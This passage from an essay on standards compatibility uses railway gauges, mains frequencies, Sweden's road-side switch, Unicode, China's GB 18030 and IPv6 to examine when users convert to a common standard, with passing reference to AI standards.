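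Foreign governments had put similar pressure on Japan two decades earlier. In 1986 a Japanese safety body adopted a design standard for skis that no foreign manufacturer met, arguing that Japanese snow was different. Büthe and Mattli recount that Japan withdrew the standard after the American and European governments began a trade dispute, though by then the season's sales were effectively over.

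A theory based on the installed base would also predict WAPI's defeat abroad. A laptop that used only WAPI could not have connected to the wireless networks in most foreign offices and airports, so buyers had good reason to prefer Wi-Fi even without a letter from the US government. The timing suggests that political pressure mattered, since China retreated at trade talks before the market had tested WAPI. But the American companies lobbied so hard partly because they had already built their products around Wi-Fi, so we cannot tell from this case how much either cause would have achieved alone.

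From 2009, China in practice required mobile phones with Wi-Fi to support WAPI too. The first iPhones officially sold in mainland China, that same year, had no Wi-Fi, but Apple and other manufacturers soon sold phones there that supported both standards. China's market was much larger by 2009 than in 2004, which gave it more leverage, as Drezner's theory would suggest. China's current strategy for AI standards can draw on a still larger market.

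## Does physical equipment become too costly to convert?

If conversion costs alone can make a common standard impossible, railways are a likely example, because changing gauge means moving rails along the whole line and refitting or replacing every locomotive and wagon. But railway histories differ widely. North American railways had six gauges in wide use in the mid-nineteenth century and practically one by the century's end. Spain and Australia still have internal breaks of gauge, where the track width changes and ordinary trains cannot continue. The record for other equipment is also mixed. Sweden moved all its traffic to the other side of the road in 1967, while Japan still has two mains frequencies.

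### When a railway line converts

In Arthur's model, adopters chose once and could never switch. Puffert (2001), in *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks*, placed similar adopters on a map, where each cares most about its neighbours' choices, and let them convert. His imaginary continent has 256 local railway lines on a grid, most with six neighbours. Builders complete the lines one at a time in random order and choose a broad or narrow gauge for each, weighing their engineers' preference against the value of connecting with existing lines. Once the grid is full, any line can switch gauge.

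A line gains 1 unit of benefit for each immediate neighbour that shares its gauge, and 0.08 for each line in the connected network it belongs to. Converting costs 10 units, so a line converts if the other gauge would give it over 10 units more benefit than its present one. If a line has equal numbers of broad and narrow neighbours, only the sizes of the two networks matter, and it converts when the other network is more than 10/0.08 = 125 lines larger than its own.

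In one run of the model, the full grid contained a broad-gauge network of 160 lines and two narrow-gauge networks of 15 and 81. A line in the 15-line network would gain 0.08 × (160 − 15) = 11.6 by changing to the broad gauge, which is more than 10, so all 15 convert. A line in the 81-line network would gain only 0.08 × (160 − 81) = 6.3, so it stays narrow. After the 15 have joined the broad network, the gain rises to 7.5, which is still too little. One of the 81 converts anyway, because far more of its neighbours are broad than narrow. The run ends with 176 broad lines and 80 narrow ones, and no line would benefit from converting alone.

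Puffert then repeated the run after raising every line's preference for the narrow gauge by 0.0001, on a scale where preferences range over a whole unit. This switched a single, closely balanced line from broad to narrow. Lines built later around it also adopted the narrow gauge, so it ended up joining the two narrow networks instead of two broad ones. The combined narrow network was now the largest, and eventually the whole continent converted to its gauge.

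Puffert ran the model 1,600 times to see how often such a continent ends up with one gauge. Only 0.2 percent of runs had a single gauge when the last line opened, but 78.8 percent had one after lines had finished converting. In smaller sets of runs, halving the conversion cost raised the share to 91.2 percent, and raising the cost by half cut it to 46.7 percent. When conversion was free, every run ended with one gauge. A single gauge was also more likely if the first four lines happened to choose the same one, with 92.8 percent of those runs ending that way.

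These percentages depend on the numbers Puffert put in, and he says that no version of the model corresponds closely to a real continent. It leaves out cities, mountains and trunk routes. The results also depend heavily on the number of lines. On a grid of 144 lines, only 39.2 percent of runs ended in one standard, because one network can rarely get 125 lines ahead of another when there are so few. We therefore cannot use the model to estimate how often ten or thirty governments would reach a common standard. It does show that a continent can begin divided almost every time and still usually end up with one standard, provided that lines can convert at a bearable cost.

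### Who pays for the neighbours' gain

A line that converts also affects other lines. In the run that ended with 176 broad lines and 80 narrow ones, a narrow line would gain about 7.7 by converting. The broad lines would gain more from the conversion than the remaining narrow lines would lose, and Puffert shows that this net gain equals the converting line's own. If the other lines passed their net gain on as a side payment, the conversion cost the line could afford would double from 7.7 to 15.4. In this run, that would be enough to put the whole continent on one gauge.

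The 80 narrow lines could also convert without outside money if they all did so on the same day. Each would keep its old partners and gain 176 new ones, a benefit worth 14.1 against a cost of 10. If every railway on both sides contributed, they could afford to end any split, even an equal one, as long as conversion cost no more than about 20.4 per line.

Puffert found no real case in which all the railways of a region shared the cost of conversion, and few in which railways on the majority gauge paid others to convert. One exception was in 1865 and 1866, when a Canadian company laid a third rail across southwestern Ontario so that American trains could use its broad-gauge line. Two American railways, one at each end of the line, paid a substantial share of the cost, according to Puffert's history of North American gauges.

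Common ownership did much more to reduce differences in gauge. In 1869 the Pennsylvania Railroad took long leases on three routes across Ohio with a gauge an inch and a half wider than its own. It narrowed the Ohio track and widened its original track by half an inch each, which brought the gauges close enough for its wagons to run on both.

### Early and late regrets in Europe

Most of western Europe took its gauge of 1,435 millimetres from George Stephenson, either directly or by buying British locomotives. In the late 1830s and 1840s, the governments of the Netherlands (1,945 millimetres), Baden (1,600), Russia (1,524) and Spain (1,672) chose broader gauges because their engineers thought them more advanced. According to Puffert, all four eventually regretted the choice, but only two converted.

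The Netherlands soon regretted its choice of gauge. Belgium had a good railway with a common-gauge connection to Germany and was taking transit trade away from Dutch ports. When Prussia showed interest in a link to Amsterdam and Rotterdam in the early 1850s, the Netherlands converted. Baden had hoped its neighbours would adopt its gauge, but they preferred Stephenson's, so Baden converted in 1854 and 1855, just as it was starting a new wave of construction.

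Spain and Russia lay at the edges of the continent and exchanged little traffic with its centre, so their gauges caused them little trouble at first. By the time the difference mattered, they had built large networks. It began to affect Russia in the 1860s, when the main Russian network reached Russian-ruled Poland, which had adopted Stephenson's gauge in 1839. Puffert rejects the common belief that Russia chose its gauge to keep out invading armies.

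The Dutch and the Badeners discovered that they had chosen the wrong gauge while it was still cheap to change, because they lived between countries that already shared a different one. They had shown no more foresight than the Spanish and the Russians.

Britain's Great Western Railway, which ran west from London, began with a gauge of seven feet and was late to convert to the narrower Stephenson gauge. Parliament restricted the spread of the seven-foot gauge in 1846, and the company later acquired many Stephenson-gauge lines. From 1868 it converted in stages, running trains of both gauges over three-rail track on its main routes. Network Rail, which maintains the country's track, describes in *Why the end of the gauge war didn't standardise Britain's railway* (2021) how workers converted the last 213 miles over a few days in May 1892.

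Network Rail still maintains three types of rail. One dates from Victorian times, and engineers have to replace it with the same type because the newer ones do not fit its fastenings. It survives on quiet lines where renewal is not worth the money. The same trains can run over all three types, so the difference causes little trouble, far less than a break of gauge.

### Spain in 2026

Spain has spent heavily on working around its gauge, now 1,668 millimetres, and in places on replacing it. It built most of its high-speed network to the European gauge, which creates a break of gauge wherever a high-speed line meets an old one. The European gauge was chosen to connect Spain with its neighbours, but so far it has created more breaks of gauge for domestic travellers than it has removed for international ones. According to infoLibre's *La CNMC urge al Gobierno a despejar el camino al tren español*,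 91 domestic passenger trains a day pass through devices that adjust the spacing of their wheels as they roll. Only about eight high-speed trains a day run between Spain and France.

Spain has 16 gauge changers, which cost between 7 and 16.5 million euros each. At the highest price, all 16 would cost 264 million euros. But the trains that can use them are expensive and only two manufacturers make them, of which only one makes trains that can run at 300 kilometres an hour. Freight is in a worse position because nobody sells a gauge-changing system for wagons, so workers have to move the cargo to another train or change the axles.

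A 2024 EU regulation required countries with a different gauge to assess by 19 July 2026 whether to convert, and to draw up a migration plan within a year of finishing the assessment. El Periódico's *Competencia presiona a Puente para que haga público el coste millonario* (2026) reports that Spain's competition regulator urged the government to publish the cost as soon as possible and to consider track that serves both gauges.

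The transport ministry estimates that converting the Iberian track gauge to the European one would take about 30 years and cost at least 20 billion euros, according to Ara's *Transports believes that adapting the Iberian track gauge to the European one* (2026). De la Torre's *Europa quiere acabar con la particular excepción ibérica del tren español* (2026) cites a report in El País, based on internal ministry documents, that puts the cost at 30 billion euros over the same period. The ministry opposes full conversion, so an independent estimate would be useful.

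Even the lower figure, 20 billion euros, is hard to justify by passenger traffic alone. At 5 percent, the interest would be 1 billion euros a year. The 91 daily trains make about 33,000 passages through gauge changers annually, so conversion would have to save about 30,000 euros per passage to cover the interest. Freight and international traffic would have to supply most of the benefit.

Around 2001 Puffert put the cost of conversion at 5 billion dollars. Prices in Spain have less than doubled since then, so inflation explains only part of the increase, though the estimates may not cover the same work. During routine maintenance, Spain was also installing concrete sleepers that accept either gauge, so that workers could later move the rails without replacing the sleepers. A country can therefore reduce the cost of conversion long before it decides to convert.

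For now, Spain will keep the Iberian gauge on the Atlantic corridor but continue converting the Mediterranean one to European gauge, according to La Voz de Galicia's *Transportes no adaptará las vías del corredor atlántico al ancho europeo* (2026). The governments of Galicia and Asturias object to keeping the Iberian gauge indefinitely, La Voz de Galicia's *El informe sobre el ancho de vía que el Gobierno remitió* (2026) reports. On the Mediterranean corridor, the infrastructure company Adif has carried out a night-time trial for the planned 2027 conversion of the line between Castelló and Tarragona, according to Diari València's *Adif tests track gauge change for Mediterranean Corridor*.

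After that conversion, freight trains on the section will have no Iberian-gauge alternative (El Estrecho Digital, 2026). Companies have already bought 37 locomotives for the European gauge, which cannot run on the rest of the Iberian network. Portugal faces a similar choice. It studied two ways of converting and has ruled out a change in the short term (Bustos, 2026, *Infraestruturas de Portugal apuesta por mantener el ancho ibérico*). Because its only land border is with Spain, Portugal would have to coordinate any later migration with Spain.

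Meanwhile, the EU's common technical specification for railway infrastructure applies to networks with five different gauges, including the Iberian one, as the Spanish regulator CNMC notes. Railways can therefore harmonise many other features of their track before they agree on a gauge.

### Australia's rising bill

Australia had the best opportunity to avoid the problem. In the early 1850s New South Wales chose a gauge of 5 feet 3 inches and persuaded Victoria and South Australia to do the same. New South Wales then appointed a new chief engineer, who preferred Stephenson's gauge, and switched to it. Victoria, which had already ordered equipment from Britain, asked the colonial administration in London to intervene, but London refused on the principle that governments should leave such matters alone.

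Puffert gives three later estimates of what it would have cost to repair the split:

| Year | Estimated cost of repair |
|---|---|
| 1853 | £15,000–£20,000 |
| 1897 | £2.4 million |
| 1913 | £12.1 million |

The cost rose at least 600-fold in sixty years. Inflation explains very little of this, since prices in Britain, which supplied much of the equipment, were about the same in 1913 as in 1853. Most of the increase came from the growth of the network. The first Australian steam railway did not open until 1854, so the earliest estimate covered little more than plans and orders. By 1913 the country had well over 10,000 miles of line. But the network did not grow fivefold between 1897 and 1913, so either the cost per mile also rose or the last estimate covered more work.

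The estimate grew by 11 or 12 percent a year until 1897 and by about 10.5 percent afterwards. This looks like the exponential growth that Faveri and colleagues claim for late reconciliation, but the traffic that would have benefited from a common gauge was growing too.

The low cost of converting early was not enough to make the colonies act. By the earliest estimate, they could have repaired the split in 1853 for the price of a few locomotives. But breaks of gauge were still a distant prospect, and no colony had an urgent reason to give way. Once the breaks had become expensive, the separate government railways argued for decades about how to divide the cost.

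The national government eventually paid for much of the work to fix the gauge mismatch. Between 1957 and 1982 it sponsored new Stephenson-gauge routes to link the state capitals. It also took over South Australia's railways, so the broad-gauge lines there had the same owner as the transcontinental railway. Victoria and South Australia converted their most important routes in the 1990s. Freight trains can now travel between all the mainland state capitals on one gauge, but Melbourne's suburban trains still use the broad gauge, and most of Queensland's railways use a narrow one.

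### The American South in two days

By the early 1880s almost all American railways outside the South used Stephenson's gauge or one close enough to exchange trains with it. About 70 percent of southern track had a five-foot gauge. Where the two gauges met, steam hoists lifted each wagon so that workers could swap its wheel assemblies. This took a few minutes per wagon but much longer for a train, and a wagon on borrowed wheels had to run slowly because it might tip over on curves. Railways also needed yards full of spare wheels and had to pay clerks to keep track of them.

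Two large railways converted their southern lines early, the Illinois Central in 1881 and the Mobile and Ohio in 1885. This put competing routes at a disadvantage and created new breaks of gauge inside the South. Managers of the other main railways began to discuss converting together, and in February 1886 they agreed to do so on 31 May and 1 June.

In the preceding weeks their workers removed many of the spikes that held the rails to the wooden ties and adjusted some of the rolling stock. On 30 May all traffic stopped. Over the next day and a half, teams moved one rail three inches inwards along 13,000 miles of track and spiked it down again. The new gauge was 4 feet 9 inches, half an inch wider than Stephenson's, because the Pennsylvania Railroad used that width and trains could run on either gauge.

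Puffert estimates that conversion cost about 150 dollars a mile for track and equipment, or nearly 2 million dollars in all. In *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, the economist Gross (2019) extrapolates from the accounts of the largest southern railway to a lower total of at least 1.2 million dollars, or about 92 dollars a mile. A smaller railway spent nearly twice as much per mile. Its total bill was about 1.6 times what it had been spending each year on hoists and wages at its breaks of gauge, so it could expect to recover the money in less than two years.

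Conversion was not always so cheap. In 1871 the Ohio and Mississippi Railroad spent an estimated 1,066 dollars a mile on track alone, plus 5,060 dollars on each locomotive. One narrow-gauge line cost 7,500 dollars a mile to convert with minimal improvements. The southern railways had light track with rails that were easy to move, and their cost of 150 dollars a mile comes to roughly 2,400 dollars a kilometre in 2019 prices. Spain's estimates work out at about 1.8 to 2.7 million euros per kilometre of Iberian-gauge line, roughly a thousand times as much.

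### What the cartel contributed

Most of the railways that converted in 1886 belonged to a cartel, the Southern Railway and Steamship Association, which had formed in 1875 after a series of price wars. Its members fixed freight rates and divided the traffic among themselves, and any that carried more than their share had to compensate the others. The cartel gave managers a regular place to meet, and they first agreed on the conversion at its annual convention in July 1885.

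The cartel also kept careful records of who carried what, and Gross used them to measure the effect of the conversion. He studied merchandise shipments on 52 routes from four northern ports to 13 southern cities, covering three years before the change and four years after it. He compared rail shipments with those sent by steamship, which bypassed the breaks of gauge. He also compared short routes with long ones, because swapping wheels cost the same however far a wagon was going and so added proportionately more to the cost of a short journey.

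On the shortest quarter of the routes, the railways' share of traffic rose from 40 to 56 percent. On the longest quarter it fell from 23 to 19 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance. Gross estimated that rail traffic on a 500-mile route rose by about 50 percent and steamship traffic fell by about 30 percent, and that the effect disappeared beyond 700 or 750 miles.

But total shipments grew no faster on the short routes than on the long ones. Prices did not fall either. Rate tables for 36 of the routes show almost no changes between March 1886 and July 1887, and the few changes were small increases. Merchants could send goods by a more convenient train, but these records do not show that they sent more. Gross's comparison would have missed any increase from the conversion that was equal on short and long routes.

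Investors expected the railways to profit from the change. By the end of June, shares in the largest southern railway, the Louisville and Nashville, had risen 17 percentage points more than would be expected from the market for railway shares. Shares in another railway that crossed the old border rose by a similar amount, but shares in railways in the interior did not.

Gross argues that the cartel made the conversion possible by letting its members keep these gains. In his model, if two competing railways both convert, they have to pass their savings on to customers and cannot recover what they spent, so neither has a reason to convert. A cartel avoids this by holding prices steady, at the customers' expense.

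The argument is plausible, but other evidence limits it. The Illinois Central and the Mobile and Ohio were not members of the cartel and had already converted on their own. Railways in Ohio and Canada also converted without it, and in Puffert's account competition for through traffic pushed railways towards the common gauge. Gross accepts that the South might have converted eventually anyway. The cartel probably better explains why so many railways converted on the same two days than why they converted at all.

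### Plugs and mains frequency

Household plugs still differ between countries, even though travellers find this a nuisance. In 1986 the International Electrotechnical Commission published a design for a plug that the whole world could use. Brazil and South Africa adopted versions of it, but most countries kept their existing plugs.

By a rough estimate, replacing a country's sockets would cost far more than its residents spend on travel adapters. Suppose a country has 25 million homes with 30 sockets each, and replacing a socket costs 10 euros. The sockets alone would cost 7.5 billion euros, on which interest at 5 percent is 375 million a year. If 10 million residents travel abroad and each buys a 5-euro adapter every five years, they spend 10 million a year on adapters. Residents would also need more adapters at home for decades, because their old appliances would not fit the new sockets.

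Manufacturers have found ways round most of the remaining problem. Many chargers accept any household voltage, so a company can sell the same laptop everywhere and change only the lead. Since the end of 2024, the EU has required new phones and many other small devices to charge through a USB-C socket. This standardises the device end of the cable, where people replace their equipment every few years.

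Japan's divided electricity supply is a more serious problem. In the 1890s Tokyo bought German generators that ran at 50 hertz, or cycles a second, while Osaka bought American ones that ran at 60. The grids that grew up around the two cities kept these frequencies, so eastern Japan still runs at 50 hertz and western Japan at 60. Power can pass between them only through converter stations.

After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, Tokyo lost many of its power stations and had to ration electricity. Western Japan had power to spare, but the converters could carry only about 1 gigawatt, roughly the output of one large reactor. Japan responded by building more converters, which have since doubled the capacity to about 2 gigawatts, and the grid companies plan to reach 3 later this decade.

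Frequency is harder to change than a plug because every generator on a connected grid has to run in step. A region cannot convert one house at a time, and its factories would need to adapt or replace many of their motors. Southern California still changed from 50 to 60 hertz in the 1940s, when its utilities sent crews to adapt customers' clocks and motors. Its neighbours already used 60 hertz, and each utility could choose the date for its own customers. Japan's two systems are both large, so neither is an obvious one to change, and adding converter capacity brings some of the benefit of a single frequency straight away.

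### Sweden changes sides

Until 1967 Swedes drove on the left, although Sweden's land neighbours, Norway and Finland, drove on the right. Most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left, as in countries that drive on the right, so drivers had a poor view of oncoming traffic when they overtook. In a 1955 referendum, 83 percent of voters rejected a change. Parliament approved it anyway in 1963.

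Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right at 5 a.m. on Sunday 3 September 1967. Workers had already moved bus stops and put up new signs under covers, and the authorities kept most private traffic off the roads during the night. Bus companies had to replace or rebuild vehicles with doors on the wrong side, and several cities gave up their trams instead of converting them. Accidents fell for a while, probably because people drove more carefully, and then returned to their usual level.

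Sweden could not have made this change gradually, since a road with some drivers on each side would be deadly. Puffert's narrow-gauge lines had to convert together to keep their connections with one another, and drivers had an even stronger reason to switch together. The government could impose the date on everyone and spread the cost through a tax on vehicles. The car fleet, the most expensive part of the installed base, hardly needed converting.

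### Why some converted and others did not

The amount of equipment does not explain who converted and who did not. Railways in the American South converted 13,000 miles of track, while the Australian colonies failed to agree on a gauge when they had hardly laid any. Whether states or companies had to convert does not explain it either. The Netherlands, Baden and Sweden were separate states and all converted, so divergence does not literally make harmonisation impossible for governments or for railway companies.

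Those who converted their equipment had more to gain from compatibility than they had to spend on conversion. The clearest case is the southern railway that recovered its money in less than two years, and the Dutch ports would have lost trade by waiting. Converting plugs is not worthwhile because an adapter costs so little. In Japan and Spain the gains from conversion are larger, but so is the cost, and converters already provide part of the benefit.

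These conversions also had somebody who could decide for most of those affected. The Great Western and the Pennsylvania Railroad owned or leased the lines they converted, the southern railways had a cartel, and Sweden's parliament was willing to overrule its voters. Australia had several governments, and for a century nobody would pay for conversion. Puffert calls Australia the clearest example of institutional failure in the history of gauge. He suggests that separate states may be worse than private firms at arranging conversions because a larger system can rarely buy out a state.

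All the converts in these cases also moved to a standard that their neighbours already shared, or to one compatible with it. Baden had wanted others to adopt its gauge, but by 1854 that contest was over, and it only had to decide whether to join the majority. The Australian colonies had no such majority to join when they began. This difference fits the argument about conflicting interests, since conversion seems to be easier when nobody has to negotiate over whose standard will win.

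Where old equipment costs too much to convert, countries sometimes build the common standard beside it. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which inherited the Russian gauge, are building a new European-gauge line to Poland while keeping their existing networks. Spain has done the same for high-speed trains since 1992. The freight-data company Upply, citing the regulator's figures, reports that the Iberian gauge's share of the Spanish network fell from 80.6 percent in 2010 to 70.5 percent in 2024. At that pace, the Iberian gauge would take nearly another hundred years to disappear.

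## Is software easier to convert than equipment?

Workers have to visit every kilometre of track to convert a railway, but a software company can write a change once and send it to a billion phones overnight. Copying the program costs almost nothing, and one program can often support two standards at once. Every run of Puffert's railway model ended with a single gauge when conversion was free, so one might expect incompatible software standards, including those in programs that test AI, to disappear quickly.

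Some national software standards have given way to international ones, but others have lasted for decades, because the program is only part of what has to be converted. A hospital that changes the format of its records still has twenty years of records in the old one. Other firms' programs that read those records may stop working, and staff have to learn the new system. A new format for exchanging messages is also useless until the recipients can read it. *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017), a paper for the board that oversees the Internet's architecture, also lists billing systems and legal requirements among the difficulties.

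One of Thaler's case histories shows that ease of copying may matter little to whether software is adopted. In 2001 Internet engineers standardised a signal that lets a congested router warn a sender to slow down, instead of just discarding data. The signal needed only a few bits in each message, but it made some home routers crash. Firewalls began to strip it out, and deployment stalled, even though the code was as easy to copy then as it was later. In the late 2000s, Linux and Windows servers started accepting the signal if the other side requested it, without requesting it themselves, so their operators ran almost no risk. Support among the million most popular web servers rose from almost none in 2008 to 65 percent in late 2014.

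### One number for each character

Computers store text as numbers, so they need a code that gives each character a number. The American code ASCII, from the 1960s, covered English letters, digits and punctuation. Other countries then made codes for their own scripts, such as KOI8 for Russian and GB 2312 for Chinese. A 1978 Japanese standard covered 6,349 kanji, the characters Japan took from Chinese. Shift JIS became a common way to store them on personal computers.

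These codes gave the same numbers different meanings. In GB 2312, the hexadecimal bytes C0 C9 stand for 郎, a character found in many Japanese men's names. A Russian computer using KOI8 would show the same bytes as "юи". A Japanese computer using Shift JIS, which encodes 郎 as 98 59, would show them as the syllables "ta" and "no". Text files seldom recorded which code they used, so readers abroad often saw gibberish.

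Unicode, which a group of mostly American companies began developing in the late 1980s, gives each character one number whatever the country. The number for 郎 is 90CE. To convert a Chinese file, a program looks up C0 C9 in a table, finds 90CE, and stores it as E9 83 8E in UTF-8, the most common form of Unicode. To convert it back, the program reads the table in the other direction. With a second table, it can write 98 59 for a Japanese program that expects Shift JIS. Because Unicode works as a hub between national codes, each code needs only one table. The codes in this example differ only in form, since they give different numbers to the same character. According to Thaler, programs can often translate differences of form seamlessly, but differences of meaning almost never.

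Conversion back to the old code, known as a round trip, mattered because firms could not replace all their software at once. A bank might buy a new program that used Unicode while its customer records stayed in Shift JIS. If some names came back changed, the bank would damage its records every time the two systems exchanged data.

To prevent this, the designers kept characters separate if one of the main national standards already did so. Taiwan's standard has separate codes for two forms of the character for "warm", 温 and 溫. ISO/IEC's *Procedure for the unification and arrangement of CJK ideographs* (2020) lists them among many pairs that would otherwise have shared a number. Chan (2016), in *Canonicalization for Variant-insensitive searching and collation*, notes that someone who searches for "water temperature" with one form will normally miss pages that use the other. The designers accepted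 this permanent nuisance so that users could convert gradually. They could not do the same for every old code. Unicode Consortium's *Han Unification History* lists three, including a later version of Taiwan's, whose rules differed so much that converting text to Unicode and back is not guaranteed to reproduce the original.

### The dispute over shared characters

Chinese, Japanese and Korean share thousands of characters, but printers in each country draw some of them slightly differently. The top of the character for "grass", 草, has three strokes in Japan and four in traditional Chinese. Unicode gives both forms the same number. This saved space in the original design, which had room for only 65,536 characters, and it lets a program recognise the same character in texts from different countries.

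Many people in Japan objected to this policy, known as Han unification. A Japanese text might appear with Chinese shapes if the computer chose the wrong font, and people cared about the exact form of the characters in their names. Under the ISO/IEC rules, experts decide whether two characters should share a code number by comparing the number of parts, their positions and their structure. They disregard smaller differences, such as a slightly longer stroke. A Japanese reader may still not accept the Chinese shape, so software usually chooses a font for each language. This works only if the software can identify the language of the text.

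The countries still reached agreement fairly quickly. Xerox and Apple had merged their character databases in 1989 to make the first Unicode draft, while China was preparing its own set. According to the Unicode Consortium, the two drafts were similar, so the two sides combined them and each added the characters it lacked. A joint Chinese, Japanese and Korean group first met in Tokyo in July 1991. It took the combined draft, under its Chinese name, as the basis for its work, checked it with rules that Japanese delegates had developed, and finished in March 1992. This is the consortium's own account, and it includes little about the objections. But the participants had an advantage over the delegates who discussed colour television, because each country could keep its own code and map it to Unicode instead of adopting a rival's.

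### China's national code

China still has its own code, GB 18030, and software sold there must support it. *Disruptive Changes in GB 18030-2022* (Constable, 2022) describes three levels of compliance. All products must support a basic set of Chinese characters. Operating systems and databases must also support an official list of 8,105, and products for government and public services must support a much larger set. China published this edition in July 2022, with effect from 1 August 2023 (IRG, *Activity Report*, 2022).

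The mandate has caused little separation because GB 18030 also refers to China's edition of the international character standard, so every Unicode number has a GB 18030 code. The old GB 2312 codes remain valid, so 郎 is still C0 C9. A company can store its text in Unicode and convert it when a Chinese customer needs the national code, so users keep nearly all the benefit of a common standard. China published everything foreign companies needed to build a converter, which it did not do for WAPI.

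Even so, a very small revision caused trouble. When China issued the 2005 edition, Unicode had no number for the rare character 龴, so the standard mapped it to E81E, one of the numbers that Unicode leaves free for private use. Unicode later gave the character the number 9FB4, and the 2022 edition changed the mapping to match. Constable calls the result a "catch-22", because a converter that adopts the new table may break documents saved under the old one, while one that keeps the old table may misread documents from newer programs.

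The 2022 edition of GB 18030 changed only 36 of 1,112,064 mappings, according to the Unicode Technical Committee's *Industry Recommendations for GB 18030 Testing & Certification* (2023). The committee suggested converting both old and new numbers to the preferred code and never converting back to the old ones, so that the preferred code would gradually replace the old numbers in stored text. HighGo's *PostgreSQL and GB18030-2022 Support* (2025) reports that in August 2025, two years after the mandate took effect, the widely used database program PostgreSQL still had the mapping from the 2000 edition.

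Keeping the two standards aligned also takes continuing work. In 2023 China drafted an amendment with several hundred characters that it urgently needed. Unicode's experts worked with China on a block of 622 characters and added it to Unicode, rather than leaving China to assign its own numbers.

### How websites changed

UTF-8 stores English letters exactly as ASCII does, so existing English text, and the commands inside web pages in any language, were already valid UTF-8. Browsers could read both the old codes and UTF-8, and a page could state which it used, so the owner of a website could switch without waiting for anyone else. The owner also gained immediately, because one page could now mix Russian, Japanese and Arabic.

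W3C's *Who uses Unicode?* reports that about 80 percent of the pages in a Google sample were in UTF-8 in January 2012, including some 16 percent that used only ASCII characters. A different survey, of the most popular websites, put the share at 86 percent in 2016. By 31 August 2026, UTF-8 had reached 99.0 percent of websites whose code the surveyors knew, according to W3Techs' *Usage statistics of character encodings for websites* (2026). The main remaining Russian code and one Japanese code had about 0.1 percent each. Shift JIS, another Japanese code, also had 0.1 percent a year earlier, according to the 2025 edition, but has since fallen below that.

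These figures do not cover email or stored files, where old codes can last longer. *Basics of Japanese multi-byte encodings*, in the manual for the popular programming language PHP, recommends an older Japanese code for email because several popular mail programs cannot recognise anything else. It also says pages for certain Japanese phone services should use Shift JIS. In both cases the sender depends on software that somebody else controls.

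### Why IPv6 has taken thirty years

Every device that communicates over the Internet needs a numerical address, which it may share with other devices. Version 4 of the Internet Protocol (IPv4), which dates from 1981, uses 32-bit addresses and so allows about 4.3 billion of them. According to Huston's *How We Measure* (2025), the Internet was doubling in size every year by 1990, and engineers expected one important class of address blocks to run out in 1994. They made the old addresses last longer by handing them out in more flexible amounts, and in December 1995 they published a successor, IPv6, with 128-bit addresses. Because no group of countries promoted a rival, the case of IPv6 shows only whether users can leave an old standard after engineers have agreed on a new one.

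IPv4 and IPv6 cannot communicate directly because an IPv4 message has exactly 32 bits for the sender's address and 32 for the recipient's, too few for a 128-bit IPv6 address. A conversion table like Unicode's would not solve this. Engineers can write any IPv4 address in IPv6 form, but there are far more IPv6 addresses, so most have no IPv4 equivalent. *The Hidden Standards War* (Kuerbis and Mueller, 2019), a study commissioned by the organisation that coordinates Internet addresses, reports that an early description of the design promised it would work with IPv4. The designers then found no way to do this and gave up the goal.

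They planned instead for each machine to run both versions, an arrangement called dual stack. APNIC's *How we measure* (2025) explains that a modern browser should choose IPv6 when a website offers both and the two are about equally fast. If the website offers only IPv4, the browser uses that. Under the plan, operators could switch IPv4 off once almost everyone had both versions.

This plan gave a lone adopter little reason to start. A network that adds IPv6 must train its staff and maintain two sets of firewall rules, but its customers reach the same websites as before. Networks that stay on IPv4 can still reach everyone, because adopters also run IPv4. Kuerbis and Mueller point out that adopters therefore bear the whole cost of compatibility. Dual stack also doesn't relieve the address shortage, since each machine still needs an IPv4 address or a share of one. Dropping IPv4 early is risky.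 At one conference with IPv6-only Wi-Fi, Microsoft staff found that 99 percent of attendees could not connect to their company networks.

Network address translation, a converter, prolonged the use of IPv4 by letting many devices share one address, much as people in an office share a phone number but have separate extensions. It complicates some services, but most applications work well enough with it. A market for unused IPv4 addresses also developed. Networks that move most of their traffic to IPv6 eventually need fewer IPv4 addresses and can sell the surplus to networks that have not moved. Kuerbis and Mueller note that successful adopters may therefore help others stay on IPv4, which resembles Farrell and Saloner's finding that converters can reduce compatibility.

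### The networks that gain from IPv6

IPv6 mainly benefits growing networks. The following example uses invented figures but follows the cost comparison in Kuerbis and Mueller's study. Suppose an operator using IPv4 pays 6 dollars per new customer for addresses and translation equipment. Adopting IPv6 would cost 2 million dollars and reduce the cost per new customer to 4 dollars. An operator that adds 5 million customers would save 8 million dollars overall, while one that adds none would lose the 2 million. Kuerbis and Mueller also found that the cost of keeping up with IPv4 falls as more of a network's traffic moves to IPv6, so an adopter gains a little when other networks follow.

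The pattern of adoption fits this explanation. Reliance Jio, which entered the Indian mobile market when IPv4 addresses were already scarce, built its network largely around IPv6. Older networks with plenty of addresses often did not convert, even where a competitor in the same country had converted most of its system. But income and outside suppliers also mattered. Differences in income per person accounted for about half the variation in adoption between countries. When the American operator T-Mobile promoted an iPhone that could not use IPv6 on its network, the operator's IPv6 share fell until Apple fixed the problem.

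Some governments have tried to give everyone else a reason to move. Japan and South Korea offered tax incentives, and Belgium and Singapore required some private companies to support IPv6. Thaler judges that few of these measures had much effect. Belgium may be an exception. Its adoption had levelled off at 59 percent by 2017, far above the world average. Three of its four largest networks had adopted IPv6 at about the same time, apparently after talks with the regulator.

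Large companies also arranged to act together. Website owners feared that visitors with faulty IPv6 connections would go to a competitor, so on World IPv6 Day in 2011 several competitors switched IPv6 on together, planning to leave it on for only a day. Some found no problems and kept it on. A second event in 2012 asked websites to turn it on permanently. The southern railways had reduced a similar risk by choosing one date in 1886, but the Internet companies could add IPv6 without removing IPv4.

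The share of users who reached Google over IPv6 first passed half on 28 March 2026, at 50.10 percent, according to *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026). APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) puts the share of the world's Internet users who can use IPv6 at 42 percent. APNIC, the address registry for Asia and the Pacific, weights each country by its number of Internet users, while Google counts its own visitors. Both have trouble measuring China, which blocks Google. Bush (2026), in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, objects that IPv6 made up only about 10 percent of traffic at a large Seattle exchange where networks connect. However, much of the traffic from the biggest video services doesn't pass through exchanges, because those services keep copies of their videos inside the networks their customers use.

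APNIC's figure was about 18 percent in 2018, so it has risen by roughly 3 points a year. At that pace it would reach 100 percent around 2045, fifty years after engineers published the standard. In 2019 Kuerbis and Mueller expected the Internet to use both versions for another twenty years, which now looks, if anything, slightly optimistic. Most users can still reach one another, but many operators have to maintain two systems.

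### Mobile telephones and the next generation

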